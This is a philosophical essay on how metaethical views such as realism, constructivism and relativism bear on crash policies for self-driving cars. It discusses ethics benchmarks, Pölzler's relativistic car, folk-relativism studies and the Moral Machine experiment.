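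In *Making Metaethics Work for AI*, Klincewicz and Frank (2018) present the choice between realism and anti-realism as a dilemma. They discuss AI that gives moral advice, for instance on sentencing criminals or in hospital ethics discussions. If engineers assume realism, they need a method for discovering moral facts, and no agreed method exists. The adviser could then tell people to do something immoral, such as giving a liver to the wrong patient, and they might feel bound to obey. If engineers assume anti-realism, the adviser resembles an automated food critic. Its opinions may be sophisticated, but users have no reason to prefer them to their own. Klincewicz and Frank conclude that realism carries the more serious risks, and that anti-realism leaves no clear reason to build the adviser.

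The claim about risk is weaker than it looks. The danger Klincewicz and Frank describe comes from trusting a bad method, and a realist can distrust her method. She may have more reason for caution than an anti-realist, since she thinks there is a fact she could be missing. Their own table of risks also lists false and harmful recommendations under anti-realism, for the case in which realism is true. They prefer the anti-realist adviser because it never claims to have found the truth, which leaves its users free to ignore it. But a car doesn't give advice, and the boy can't ignore what it does. If staying on course is wrong, it is equally wrong when the car's designers don't believe in moral facts. At most, a manufacturer convinced that it has found the moral truth may be slower to change its software.

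The claim about motive does not carry over to cars, because a car's makers need a crash policy whether or not there are moral facts. Klincewicz and Frank's more persistent worry is that anti-realist engineers must choose the starting values in some way that isn't arbitrary. Otherwise the software may preserve the customs of one time and place, or the quirks of its designers. That could easily happen with a fleet of cars. The comparison with food critics, though, fits only the view that morality is a matter of individual taste. Constructivists are also anti-realists in the broad sense, since they think moral truths depend on what people would agree to, but they needn't accept that one person's answer is as good as another's.

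Klincewicz and Frank also suggest that an anti-realist can hardly tell a moral belief from a bias, and so building biases into an AI wouldn't make anything worse. They describe Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's experiment about a disease that threatens 600 people. Participants preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 people to one with a one-third chance of saving everybody. When the same two programmes were described in terms of deaths, participants preferred the gamble to the programme in which 400 people would certainly die. An anti-realist can object to this pattern without appealing to moral facts, because someone who would choose the certain programme under one description and refuse it under the other has plans that she can't carry out together. An anti-realist official therefore has as much reason as a realist to be wary of a survey result that depends on the wording.

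### Scoring a car on its ethics

A benchmark is a set of test cases together with a measure of how well a system does on them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare programs that recognise images or translate text, and some have proposed moral dilemmas as a benchmark for ethics. A company might report that its car agrees with the majority of Moral Machine users in 92 dilemmas out of 100, that a rival's car manages only 85, and that its own car is therefore more ethical. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, and LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) deny that the conclusion follows. Their combined argument runs roughly like this:

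1. A benchmark for ethics measures how often a system picks the morally correct option.
2. It therefore needs a ground truth, meaning a correct answer for each case.
3. Moral dilemmas have no right answer by design. Philosophers use them to find out which features of a case change people's intuitions.
4. Surveys about dilemmas record what people say they prefer, and it doesn't follow that a machine ought to do it.
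5. If moral realism is false, there are no moral facts to supply the ground truth.
6. Philosophers dispute moral realism, so researchers can't take it for granted.
7. Researchers are therefore not entitled to call a system ethical because of its score.
8. Values, unlike ethics, are plainly relative to whoever holds them. Researchers should speak of values instead, and say which values they mean and whose they are.

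The third premise confuses having no answer with having no easy answer. LaCroix moves from saying that a dilemma has no clear solution to saying that it poses an inherently difficult problem. He also grants that dilemmas could serve as a test if somebody established that, for example, utilitarianism was the correct theory, which would make no sense if dilemmas couldn't have answers. Thomson thought that Footbridge had one. A benchmark also doesn't have to consist of hard cases. A car shouldn't hit a child to avoid a cardboard box, and engineers could list many such cases without contradicting any moral theory. Failing that test would be alarming, even though passing it wouldn't show whether the car would handle the case of the boy and the adult correctly.

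The fifth premise brings in metaethics, and it is false as it stands. A driving theory test has correct answers even though people invented the rules of the road. A constructivist thinks that moral answers likewise depend on people, yet any particular person can get them wrong. On this view, if the correct procedure favours swerving, a car that stays on course gives the wrong answer. An expressivist can also write a benchmark by listing the responses she is prepared to stand by and calling them correct, though the resulting score would matter little to people who don't share her attitudes and whom she can't persuade. Of the four accounts, only error theory implies that the benchmark has no correct answers.

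LaCroix and Luccioni consider a similar objection. Unicorns don't exist, yet a program can learn to tell pictures of unicorns from pictures of horses, so perhaps a moral benchmark doesn't need moral facts. They answer that the pictures are real and that people broadly agree on what a unicorn looks like. Without moral facts, a benchmark could measure only preferences or social conventions, which isn't what researchers mean when they claim to measure ethics. This answer works against anybody who treats survey majorities as moral truth, but not against the constructivist, who wants to measure the result of the procedure. She still has to defend the procedure and find some way of learning what it recommends. Moral Machine users answered as themselves and in their mood at the time, so their answers don't show what they would accept under fair conditions. The fourth and seventh premises therefore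 still hold for a benchmark made of survey answers.

LaCroix and Luccioni go further and call an ethics benchmark impossible, even if realism is true. They argue that no set of examples can cover the "long tail" of rare situations. LaCroix describes a real case from 2018, when a self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Its software had alternately classified her as a vehicle, a person and another kind of object, and it made no allowance for jaywalkers. Rare situations like this are a strong reason not to read too much into a good benchmark score. But they are also a problem for any test of how well a car recognises pedestrians, and nobody concludes that such tests are impossible.

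LaCroix and Luccioni's advice to say whose values a system follows is sound whether or not one accepts their premises. Others can check the claim "Our cars follow the preferences of 2,000 adults in Ohio", but not the claim "our cars are ethical". The boy's parents can also ask why those adults' preferences should decide what happens to their son. LaCroix and Luccioni accept that somebody still has to determine which values are appropriate. Whether moral truth varies between societies is a separate question. An official who takes their advice will know more about her policy, but she will still have to say whether it is right.

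### Dworkin's objection

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that questions about the status of morality were themselves moral questions. In *Objectivity and Truth*, Dworkin (1996) argued against what he called external scepticism, the view that moral claims can't be objectively true and that this can be shown without relying on any moral premise or taking sides in any moral dispute. He replied that anyone who denies that a moral question has a right answer is making a moral claim, which needs moral arguments like any other.

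In a 2011 talk at the Carnegie Council, Dworkin illustrated this with an argument about abortion that can easily be adapted to the crossing. One engineer says that the car must swerve, another that it must stay on course, and a third that either is permissible. A fourth says that they are all mistaken because there are no moral facts. Dworkin would say that the fourth is also taking a moral position, and that it is the same as the third's. If there are no moral duties, then the car's makers have no duty to spare either the boy or the adult.

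Dworkin's own test of a moral conviction was whether it fits with a person's other convictions and draws support from them. He denied that it needs anything like moral particles, which he jokingly called "morons", to make it true. He compared this to the wine at Oxford dinners, which people liked to describe as noble. He doubted that wine could be noble because nobody had a good argument for it, and searching the universe for particles of nobility would have been beside the point. In *Justice for Hedgehogs*, he also rejected the idea of inspecting moral truth from outside morality.

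Critics doubted that Dworkin could avoid metaphysics so easily. On Otsuka's (1996) reading, Dworkin counts a moral claim as objectively true if it would be true even if nobody thought so. Blackburn, in a reply on the review site BEARS, pointed out that Dworkin described the ordinary view of morality as "full-blooded", and argued that traces of metaphysics remained in it. As a quasi-realist, Blackburn could also say that killing the boy would be wrong whatever anyone thought. If Dworkin means only that, an expressivist can agree with him, but if he means more, he needs to explain what.

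The argument about the fourth engineer is not decisive either. An error theorist can deny that the makers have any duty without granting them permission, since she thinks moral permissions are as fictitious as duties. Similarly, a stone has no duty to lie still, but it would be odd to say it has moral permission to roll. Dworkin is right that the two engineers would act alike if neither cared about anything except moral duty. But the error theorist probably cares about other things, and may campaign for cars that spare children.

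Dworkin's objection is a bigger problem for LaCroix and Luccioni. If he is right, a researcher who says that a car must not hit a child to avoid a cardboard box doesn't need to settle the dispute over realism first. She needs only a good moral argument, which she has in that case. Dworkin is less helpful with the case of the boy and the adult. He accepted that two people could each reflect responsibly, bring all their convictions into harmony and still disagree. He thought that each should then keep their own view, but a regulator has to set one crash policy for both of them.

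### Acceptable behaviour without moral reasoning

Some researchers have tried to avoid the question by expecting less of the car. In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) reject the idea that a car has to reason morally. They think computers can't make ethical decisions because they process symbols without understanding them. Many people would dispute this about today's AI systems, but the case for a simpler car doesn't depend on it, since a car can follow a policy regardless of how much it understands.

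Their example is a coffee machine that decides whom to serve. If it gives coffee to young men and never to old women, it discriminates, even though it has no concept of age or sex. The remedy is to constrain what the machine does, which doesn't require teaching it about justice. Similarly, a car's behaviour in a crash should match the moral expectations of the people it affects. Human experts decide which features matter and write the rules, drawing partly on surveys of what the public finds acceptable.

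The rules come from an earlier project. In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) proposed that everyone on or near the road has a claim on the car's behaviour, and that the claim is stronger the worse the injury they face. Each person also has a "valence", a ranking that reflects how acceptable the public would find it to favour them. A "moral profile" sets how the car weighs its passengers against everybody else. Under one profile, the car protects the person with the highest valence unless this would put its passengers at severe risk.

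In their sample ranking of six groups, young pedestrians come first and adult pedestrians fifth. The passengers are in no danger in the case of the boy and the adult, so the car would swerve and kill the adult. The researchers offered the ranking only as an illustration and noted that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving rules out distinctions by age. Without age, the boy and the adult would rank equally as pedestrians, and the car would compare the injuries it expected to cause. The 2023 chapter adds a set of rules inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, one of which forbids endangering people who had no part in creating the dilemma. The adult was crossing with the signal and arguably had no part in creating it, so the car would stay on course and kill the boy.

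The same chapter gives a utilitarian rule, under which the car picks the action *a* with the lowest value of

Σ wᵢ · hᵢ(a)

Here hᵢ(a) is the harm that person *i* can expect from action *a*, and wᵢ is the weight that comes from that person's valence. As before, staying on course has a 50% chance of killing the boy, and swerving has an 80% chance of killing the adult. If a death counts as 10 units of harm, the boy's expected harm from staying is 5 and the adult's from swerving is 8. If the adult has a weight of 1 and the boy has a weight of *w*, the car swerves when 5*w* is greater than 8, or *w* is greater than 1.6.

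So the boy's life depends on whether somebody sets a number above or below 1.6. We can't get that number from a survey that finds most people want to protect children. Evans and colleagues suggest that engineers could adjust the weights until the car gives the desired results in a set of standard cases. Someone would still have to say which results are desired, and the choice between the boy and the adult could well be one of those cases.

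"Acceptable" can mean that people do accept something or that they ought to. Researchers can measure acceptability in the first sense, and it affects how many people will use the cars. But the public might accept a policy of sparing the rich. Evans and colleagues recognised this danger in 2020 and asked for a policy moral enough to avoid repeating the worst human inclinations. In 2023 they added that valences must not simply reflect who is popular. Those restrictions require a judgement about which public attitudes deserve to count, and that judgement can't come from public attitudes themselves.

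Appealing to acceptability therefore moves the question from the car to the people who design and approve it. In the 2023 chapter, Evans and colleagues likewise say that programming a moral theory is less of a problem than selecting one and justifying it to society. This is still an improvement, because officials can explain their decisions and change their minds. Acceptability could itself make a crash policy morally correct only if something like constructivism were true. The acceptance that mattered would then be what people would give under fair conditions, which may differ from what they tell a survey.

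## Deciding whether one policy should hold in every society

If people's acceptance can help to make a crash policy correct, it matters which people accept it. Suppose most people in one country think that the car must spare the boy, and most people in another think that it must spare the adult. According to moral universalism, one true morality applies to all people and groups, so at least one majority is mistaken. According to moral relativism, the truth of a moral judgement depends on the beliefs or practices of a person or group, so both majorities may be right.

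Pölzler (2021), in *The Relativistic Car*, argues that almost everyone writing about crash policies has assumed universalism without saying so. Some recommend minimising harm and others, like Derek Leben, recommend a rule based on Rawls, but they don't restrict their recommendations to any society. Pölzler thinks philosophers should also consider a car designed on the assumption that relativism is true. He uses a simple definition of relativism, on which an action is right if and only if most members of the relevant society or culture believe it is right. The relevant society is that of the people judging the action, whom he calls the appraisers, not necessarily that of the person who acts. This relativist differs from a constructivist in asking what people actually believe rather than what they would accept under fair conditions.

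### Law, tolerance and the difference relativism makes

Traffic law already covers speed, right of way and most other decisions on the road, and a car built in the United States for sale in Japan has to obey Japanese law. But Pölzler argues that manufacturers can't rely on the law to settle every case, because lawmakers can't anticipate every situation, especially while they are catching up with a new technology. When he wrote, driverless cars had been carrying passengers in Phoenix for more than a year, and no law there specified whether such a car should kill the boy or the adult. Legislators who want to fill such gaps still have to decide what the law should require.

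Another objection is that a universalist can be tolerant. She may hold that cars everywhere should spare the boy, and also that it would be wrong to interfere with a society that prefers to spare the adult. In practice, she would leave that society alone, as a relativist might. Pölzler agrees that universalists can and should be tolerant, but points out that neither view implies tolerance. He also cites psychological studies in which universalists tended to be less tolerant of people who disagreed with them. These findings give a universalist official a reason to guard against intolerance, but they don't show that her view is false or that she can't restrain herself. Relativists have a similar problem. If most people in a society believe that they should force their crash policy on their neighbours, then by Pölzler's definition that judgement is true for them.

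Relativism changes what counts as a justification. A universalist who says cars should spare the boy needs a reason that doesn't rest on local opinion, such as the years of life he would lose. A relativist needs to show that most people in the society believe cars should spare him. Pölzler expects this difference to affect whether customers accept the cars and how governments regulate them.

Relativism can also change what the car does if societies disagree. If most people in one culture think a certain swerve is right and most people in another think it is wrong, a relativist concludes that it is right for the first culture and wrong for the second, which a universalist can't accept. Pölzler's evidence of disagreement comes partly from the Moral Machine, whose users' preferences varied somewhat between broad groups of countries. He also draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who thinks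 that all people are born with the same six moral tendencies but that cultures develop them differently. According to Haidt, many people in the West judge mainly by care, fairness and liberty, while other cultures also strongly emphasise loyalty, authority and purity. A culture that stresses authority might, for instance, be more willing to favour people of high status.

### What happens at a border

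A relativistic car would follow the moral beliefs of the place it is driving through, not those of its manufacturer's society or its owner. Pölzler adapts the proverb about doing as the Romans do, saying that the car should do what the Romans believe is right, which may differ from what they do. Pölzler imagines a car crossing from Russia into China. The Moral Machine's users in East Asian countries gave less weight to sparing the young, so the car should give the boy's life less weight in China, and more again when it returns to Russia.

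This example doesn't fit his definition very well. A society can give less weight to the young without preferring the old. If most people on each side of the border still think that the car should spare the boy, a rule based on majority belief would have the car spare him on both sides. The difference in weights would matter only in closer cases, such as one where the boy is less likely to die than the adult.

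A more serious difficulty is the choice of appraisers. Pölzler selects the society in which the car is operating because its members' lives depend on the policy. Relativism doesn't imply this choice, though it seems fair. Someone in Moscow who says that cars in Beijing should spare the boy is also an appraiser, and if most people in her society agree with her, her judgement is true relative to that society. To give the local judgement priority, Pölzler needs a further principle, that the people most affected should decide. If this principle applies everywhere, it is a universal moral principle. If it applies only where most people believe it, then a manufacturer whose own society rejects the principle could ignore local beliefs without doing anything wrong by that society's standards.

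### A country with two regions

Pölzler admits that his definition leaves the terms "society", "majority", "moral" and "belief" open. An invented country shows how much depends on them. Of the 6 million people in the north, 70% would spare the boy, and of the 4 million in the south, 30% would. So 4.2 million northerners and 1.2 million southerners would spare him, which is 54% of the whole population.

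If the country is one society, the car spares the boy everywhere. If the north and south are separate societies, it spares the boy in the north and the adult in the south. Relativism doesn't determine which description is correct. Pölzler notes that a culture could be as large as a group of countries or as small as Bavaria or South Carolina, so a car might need two settings or thousands. Regional rules leave fewer people living under a policy they think wrong, 3 million instead of 4.6 million under the national rule. But dividing the regions into towns could reduce the number again, and if the dividing continued, each household would eventually be its own society.

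A majority could mean more than half or two-thirds, as some constitutions require for important changes. If two-thirds is required, the country as a whole has no rule, because neither side reaches that share. The car must still do something when its brakes fail, and by Pölzler's definition neither option would be right. Yet each region taken separately reaches two-thirds, with 70% on one side or the other. Pölzler adds that people may hold values they can't easily compare, such as safety and efficiency in setting speed limits. Their judgements about different cases may then be inconsistent, in which case no way of counting them will produce a coherent policy.

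The word "moral" matters because a person who says the car should spare the boy may be reporting a moral belief, a personal preference or a social convention. Philosophers disagree about how to tell these apart. Suppose 1.2 million of the northerners who would spare the boy say, when pressed, that this is only a preference. Among those who hold a moral belief, 4.6 million would then favour the adult and 4.2 million the boy. The adult's side is now larger, although it is still less than half of the population.

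Finally, a person's belief could mean her immediate reaction or her opinion after careful thought. If half a million people who at first would spare the boy change their minds after a day's discussion, the national count for sparing him falls from 5.4 million to 4.9 million out of 10 million, and the car spares the adult everywhere.

| How the terms are understood | Whom the car spares in the north | Whom the car spares in the south |
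|---|---|---|
| One society, simple majority | The boy | The boy |
| Two societies, simple majority | The boy | The adult |
| One society, two-thirds majority | No rule | No rule |
| Two societies, two-thirds majority | The boy | The adult |
| One society, simple majority after discussion | The adult | The adult |

An official who accepts relativism therefore still has to decide whether the boy in the south lives. She can't define "society" by asking what most of society believes, because she would first need to know which people to ask.

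### Why disagreement doesn't prove relativism

Pölzler calls the argument from moral diversity the best-known and most powerful argument for relativism. Cultures disagree about many moral questions. If universalism is true, then whenever two cultures hold opposite views, at least one is mistaken, and it seems implausible that so many people could be so wrong. Proponents of the argument say the better explanation is that each culture has its own moral truth.

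Disagreement by itself is very weak evidence for relativism. People long disagreed about whether the earth moves, but the answer didn't depend on what they believed. The relativist has to show that moral disagreement is different, and Pölzler lists what this would require.

She first has to show that the disagreement is moral. Two cultures that disagree about abortion may agree that it is wrong to cause needless pain and disagree only about whether a fetus can feel any. In the invented country, southerners may know that drivers there rarely stop at crossings and think people will be safe only if everybody can rely on the signal. The northerners might agree with the southern rule if they lived in the south. Both regions would then share a moral principle and apply it to different facts.

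She also has to address the possibility that people miss a universal truth because they reason badly or favour themselves. If 70% of southerners are middle-aged and most of them want the car to spare the middle-aged adult, self-interest explains their answer at least as well as a separate moral truth does. She also has to show that relativism explains the disagreement better than error theory does. Pölzler thinks some existing work suggests that relativists might meet these challenges, but he presents his case as preliminary.

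The claim that so many people can't be mistaken is also a problem for relativism. If the two regions are separate societies, the majority is right in each, so 1.8 million northerners and 1.2 million southerners are wrong. If the country is one society, 4.6 million people are wrong, including most of the south. A universalist who thinks the car should spare the boy also says that 4.6 million are wrong. Relativism can reduce the number of people who are wrong, but it still implies that millions are. It also implies that a northerner who argues for sparing the adult is wrong until she persuades enough people, and then becomes right even though her argument is no better.

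### What lay people think about moral truth

Pölzler's other argument starts from how ordinary people understand morality. He thinks an account of moral concepts should fit how people use them, or philosophers will end up discussing something only they care about. Many philosophers have assumed that ordinary people are objectivists, who think that when two people disagree about a moral question, at least one must be wrong. If most people are relativists instead, that gives some support to relativism.

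*Folk Moral Relativism* (Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, 2011) compares moral judgements to statements about the seasons. An American and an Australian who disagree about whether January is a winter month can both be right, but a survey about two Americans would never reveal that people understand this. Sarkissian and colleagues suspected that earlier studies of moral disagreement had missed relativism in the same way, because they asked only about people from one culture.

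In their first experiment, 223 students at Baruch College in New York read about a man who kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive, and another who stabs a passer-by to test a new knife. In each case, a classmate thinks the act is wrong and a second person thinks it is permissible. Depending on the group, the second person was a fellow student, a member of the Mamilons, an invented Amazonian tribe with a warrior culture, or a Pentar, an extraterrestrial whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. The students rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that at least one of the two must be wrong. The average was 5.4 for the fellow student, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar.

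A second experiment, with 151 students in Singapore, found a similar pattern. In a third, 61 students in South Carolina considered all three judges and still distinguished between them, with averages of 5.2, 4.3 and 3.7, so they seem to have thought that different answers were appropriate. In a fourth experiment, whether the killer and the stabber were American or Algerian made much less difference than who the judge was.

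Sarkissian and colleagues also checked that students weren't simply unwilling to call a Mamilon wrong about anything. Among 88 Duke University students, average agreement that somebody must be wrong was 3.3 for moral disagreements with a Mamilon and 5.5 when the Mamilon thought that pasta grows on trees or that Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter. In a sixth experiment, the researchers asked another 90 Duke students separately whether a belief must be incorrect and whether someone lacked good reason to hold it. Compared with the factual cases, students were less inclined in the moral cases to say that one of the beliefs must be incorrect, but more inclined to say that someone lacked a good reason.

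Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, suspected that participants had imagined that the judges were considering different acts. A Mamilon who approves of a stabbing might think the victim had agreed to it as part of a ritual. Sousa and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 600 American adults and again found that agreement fell (5.8, 4.9 and 4.3). But participants were also progressively less likely to assume that the second judge understood that the victim did not want to be stabbed.

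For a new experiment with 244 people, Sousa and colleagues therefore specified that the victim was innocent and was stabbed against their will. They made similar changes to the other story and simplified the answers. When both judges were American, 82% of people now said that only the judge who condemned the act was correct. The figure was 74% when the other judge was a Mamilon and 53% when it was the alien. In a further study, the figure for the alien rose to 70% or more if the alien understood that people dislike being stabbed because it hurts. Sousa and colleagues concluded that people are objectivists about harmful acts they perceive as unjust.

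This is a strong reply to Sarkissian and colleagues on stabbing, but it doesn't settle how people think about the boy and the adult. Almost everyone in Sousa and colleagues' studies thought the stabbing was unjust, whereas a car that has to hit one of two people is a harder case. Someone who is an objectivist about murder could be a relativist about swerving. The same person might be an objectivist about a car that deliberately hits members of a minority, which would be a problem for the relativistic car.

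Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, gave people more positions to choose from. They excluded 55 people for reasons such as failing attention checks or finishing too quickly, which left 117 American participants from Mechanical Turk and the College of Charleston. Participants first learned to distinguish moral judgements from claims about the nature of morality. They then answered general questions about moral truth and judged disagreements about particular statements, for example on abortion and the death penalty. If a participant said that only one of two people from the same culture could be right, the researchers also asked about people from different cultures, because a cultural relativist would answer differently in that case.

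Anti-realist answers made up 77% of responses to the general questions and almost 90% of responses to the particular disagreements. Half of the participants gave consistently anti-realist answers, and nobody gave consistently realist ones. For the particular disagreements, only 24% of responses fitted cultural relativism, the view on which Pölzler bases his car, while 42% fitted individual subjectivism, the view that moral truth depends on what each person believes. If lay opinion is a guide to the nature of morality, these results support a separate moral truth for each road user over a common one for each society, and no crash policy could follow all of those truths at once.

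Pölzler and Wright acknowledge that their results may not hold outside the West, and that their questions offered more anti-realist answers than realist ones. Their instructions may also have led people to reflect more than usual. Beebe, Qiaoan and colleagues found in *Moral Objectivism in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (2015) that Chinese, Polish and Ecuadorian participants showed very similar patterns in treating ethical statements as objective. They were influenced by how strongly they felt and how much they thought their society agreed. Pölzler's later book, *A Philosophical Perspective on Folk Moral Objectivism*, nevertheless concludes that lay people are not objectivists.

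Even if studies clearly showed that people regard moral truth as relative, this would give relativism only modest support, because people could be wrong about that, as they can be about how their own memory works. The studies also conflict, and 74% of people can look like objectivists about a disagreement between cultures when a questionnaire describes the act more fully. An official shouldn't choose between universalism and relativism on this evidence.

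### Advantages and costs of a relativistic car

Pölzler doesn't think relativism, even if true, would settle how to program cars. He thinks officials should also consider practical consequences and whether a policy is technically and politically feasible, especially while they are uncertain which view of morality is true. He claims that the relativistic car has several practical advantages.

One is faster uptake, because Pölzler expects people to prefer cars that do what they think is right. He thinks this effect will be stronger where the passengers' own safety is at stake. But in surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, people were reluctant to buy the self-sacrificing cars they approved of. The majority may therefore prefer not to ride in a car that follows its moral beliefs. Pölzler's prediction is more plausible in the case of the boy and the adult, where no passenger is in danger.

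He also thinks that a relativistic car involves less moral doubt, because universalists have to choose among many versions of utilitarianism, deontology and other theories, while a relativist only has to find out what people believe. But he compares the doubt within each view and leaves out the chance that relativism is false. Someone who believed that a coin toss determines the right act would have even less moral doubt, but that would be no reason to program cars her way. The invented country also shows that a relativist has to do more than find out what people believe.

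The most persuasive advantage of relativistic cars is that they would avoid what Pölzler calls moral colonialism. In 2021 he expected companies in the United States, Germany and Japan to make most self-driving cars. If they gave every car the same crash policy, a small part of humanity would impose its moral views on the rest. Azim Shariff, one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, had urged manufacturers to be sensitive to cultural differences. Pölzler warns that people may resent a policy from abroad and refuse the cars, which would delay their benefits. The worry now applies to Chinese companies too, because Baidu's driverless service is growing abroad. A relativistic car could still impose the national majority's policy on a region, as the national rule does in the south.

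The obvious problem is that majorities can be racist or sexist. If most people in a society believe that cars should spare white people before people of colour, the simple form of relativism implies that cars there ought to do so. Pölzler treats this mainly as an objection to the truth of relativism and gives it little weight as a practical problem. Such a policy would be popular where it applied, so it wouldn't slow the introduction of the cars. Perhaps few societies would want one, and human rights law would sometimes limit it. He mentions that Moral Machine users in every cultural group tended, if anything, to favour women.

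This conclusion is too hasty, because the people whom the policy put at greater risk would hardly accept it just because the majority did. They might reasonably stay away from roads where the cars drove. Their deaths and their loss of freedom are practical consequences by any ordinary standard. Pölzler's reassurance about sexism is also odd, because a car that favoured women would discriminate by sex too.

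Pölzler is more worried about manipulation. Udo Di Fabio, who led Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, suggested that China could program cars to spare people with high scores in its social credit system, which rewards civic behaviour and penalises its opposite. Rich people could also bribe officials or manufacturers to protect their families. Someone could tamper with a universalist car too, but Pölzler thinks the risk is greater with a relativistic one. Its software will be updated often to follow public opinion, which makes an improper change harder to notice. Its policy also depends on surveys or referendums, and a government can alter their wording, choose whom to ask or suppress an unwelcome result. Researchers who were trying to be fair got very different majorities on age by changing the third option in a dilemma, so a dishonest government could skew the results considerably.

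The survey data that a relativist needs are also missing. Pölzler wants representative samples instead of internet volunteers, and questions realistic enough to show how people would judge real traffic. He also wants the surveys repeated at short intervals, since opinions will probably change while the cars are new. Some universalist policies need a lot of data too, because a utilitarian has to predict what each manoeuvre will do. But a relativist without survey data has no other argument for her policy.

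### Wong's limits on relativism

The philosopher David Wong defends pluralistic relativism, which avoids some of these results. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Natural Moralities*, this view holds that there is more than one true morality, but that human nature and circumstances place significant universal limits on what a true morality can be. Pölzler suggests that, for cars, this could mean that sparing the boy is right in some societies and sparing the adult in others, while a policy of always favouring men or white people is wrong everywhere. Pölzler finds qualified versions of relativism like this one the most plausible.

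The limits bring back some universalism. If a racist crash policy is wrong whatever people believe, then at least one moral judgement about cars holds in every society. Wong is still a relativist, because he thinks that several moralities can stay within the limits and be true. A universalist might reply that the one true morality permits societies to choose between the boy and the adult. She and Wong would approve the same policies in the two regions, but they would disagree about whether a northerner is right to say that cars must spare the boy. Wong can say that this claim is true in the northern morality, while the universalist says that it is false because either choice is permissible.

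It is hard for the official to know where the limits lie. Germany's ethics commission rules out distinctions by age as well as by sex. If the ban on age distinctions is a universal limit, the northern policy is unacceptable when it favours the boy because he is young, however many northerners support it. If it isn't, somebody has to explain why age differs from sex. Counting northern and southern opinions can't explain this difference, since the limits are meant to overrule such counts.

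It is also uncertain how much can be ruled out by facts about human nature. A society probably couldn't last long if its members were free to kill each other at will, so a limit on killing is easy to defend on these grounds. But societies that discriminate by race or sex have lasted for centuries. To exclude a racist crash policy, Wong's approach seems to need a further claim about what a morality must do for each person living under it, which looks like a universal moral principle.

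### Local policies without relativism

Pölzler says he doesn't endorse the relativistic car. He wanted to start a discussion, regards both universalism and relativism as open possibilities, and doesn't try to weigh the advantages and disadvantages overall. He does think that the relativistic car may do better on the practical points he considers, and that adding at least some relativism to cars deserves further study.

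In *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) use Pölzler's argument to reply to the philosopher John Harris, who had compared the Moral Machine to deciding whether the world is flat by asking what people would prefer. They answer that anyone who thinks public opinion is irrelevant to morality may have to accept universalism, which Pölzler showed to be more controversial than people suppose. They also credit him with the view that relativism is perhaps the more convincing position, which is stronger than his own conclusion. They think relativism would make it easier to give public preferences some weight.

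A universalist can give weight to local views too. Suppose that the southern region would have 400 road deaths a year if humans did all the driving and 40 if driverless cars did. If the cars follow the southern majority and people use them for 60% of driving, there are 160 + 24 = 184 deaths a year. If the cars follow the national rule and southerners use them for only 50%, there are 200 + 20 = 220. A utilitarian who believes in one true morality for everybody would then choose separate policies for the north and the south, even if she thought most southerners were mistaken about the boy, because the southern policy saves 36 lives a year. Other universalists could reach a similar result from the principle that communities should govern themselves.

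So the practical case for local policies doesn't depend on relativism, and Wong's position shows that the case for limiting them doesn't depend on universalism about every moral question. An official could let the regions differ over the boy and the adult but not let either region rank people by race. She would have to defend that limit even if a racist policy increased the use of the cars, and the calculation about southern road deaths would then count against her.

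Paulo and colleagues likewise accept that some majorities should not prevail. They give the example of a population that is 70% elderly, where a majority votes that cars should spare the elderly before the young. The boy at the crossing is in a similar position if only adults answer the survey, because they are all too old to be protected by a policy that would spare him.

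## Finding out whose values a survey or a model contains

An official who wants a crash policy to reflect public opinion needs evidence of what the public thinks. The best-known evidence comes from *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), which reported 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Other researchers have since used the results to build a voting system for cars and to score language models. An official offered a system like this should ask whose answers went into it and how its makers combined them.

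### The dilemmas and what they made visible

The website opened in June 2016. Users saw dilemmas in sets of 13. In each dilemma, a car's brakes had failed, and the user clicked on one of two pictured outcomes. Each outcome killed one group of one to five characters and spared another. The software chose the characters from a list of 20, which included boys and girls, elderly people, athletes, large people, doctors, executives, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A written description appeared only if the user clicked a button.

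The researchers wanted to measure nine factors. Six concerned the characters: whether they were humans or pets, many or few, female or male, young or old, fit or large, and of high or low social status. Each set contained two dilemmas about each of these six factors and one with a random mixture of characters. The other three factors varied across all the dilemmas: whether the car would have to swerve to spare a group, whether the group was in the car or on the crossing, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

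Users could respond only to features that the designers had included. For social status, the main analysis compared homeless people with executives. In a footnote to the supplement, Awad and colleagues say that they don't endorse valuing some people above others and don't think cars should discriminate on any of these grounds. No character was identifiable by religion or as a wheelchair user, and none was related to the person answering. A rule fitted to the data can therefore give extra weight to executives but can't specially protect wheelchair users, however many people would want it to.

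### How much each factor counted

To separate the factors, the researchers used conjoint analysis, a method that varies several features at once and estimates how much each contributes to people's choices. They turned every dilemma into two records, one for each group, and noted whether the user had spared that group. The software varied the other features at random, so these largely cancel out in a comparison of all the younger groups with all the older ones. The effect of age is then a difference between two probabilities:

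P(spared, if younger) − P(spared, if older) = 0.49

Every age dilemma set a younger group against an older one, so the two probabilities add up to 1. They must be about 0.745 and 0.255, which means users spared the younger group roughly three times out of four.

The other two strong preferences were for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Users also tended to spare people who crossed legally, people of higher status, fit people and women. The preference for staying on course was only 0.06, or about 53% to 47%. Awad and colleagues thought this preference and the one for pedestrians over passengers were too weak to matter much for policy.

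The size of an effect depends partly on how the designers paired the groups. If half of the age dilemmas had paired two equally young or two equally old groups, each group in those dilemmas would have had a 50% chance of survival. Over all the age dilemmas, a young group's chance would have fallen to (0.745 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.6225, an old group's would have risen to 0.3775, and the effect of age would have halved to 0.245. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that such pairings would halve five of the nine effects and increase those for legality, swerving and being a passenger. So the published order of the effects doesn't reliably show whether people care more about age than about the signal.

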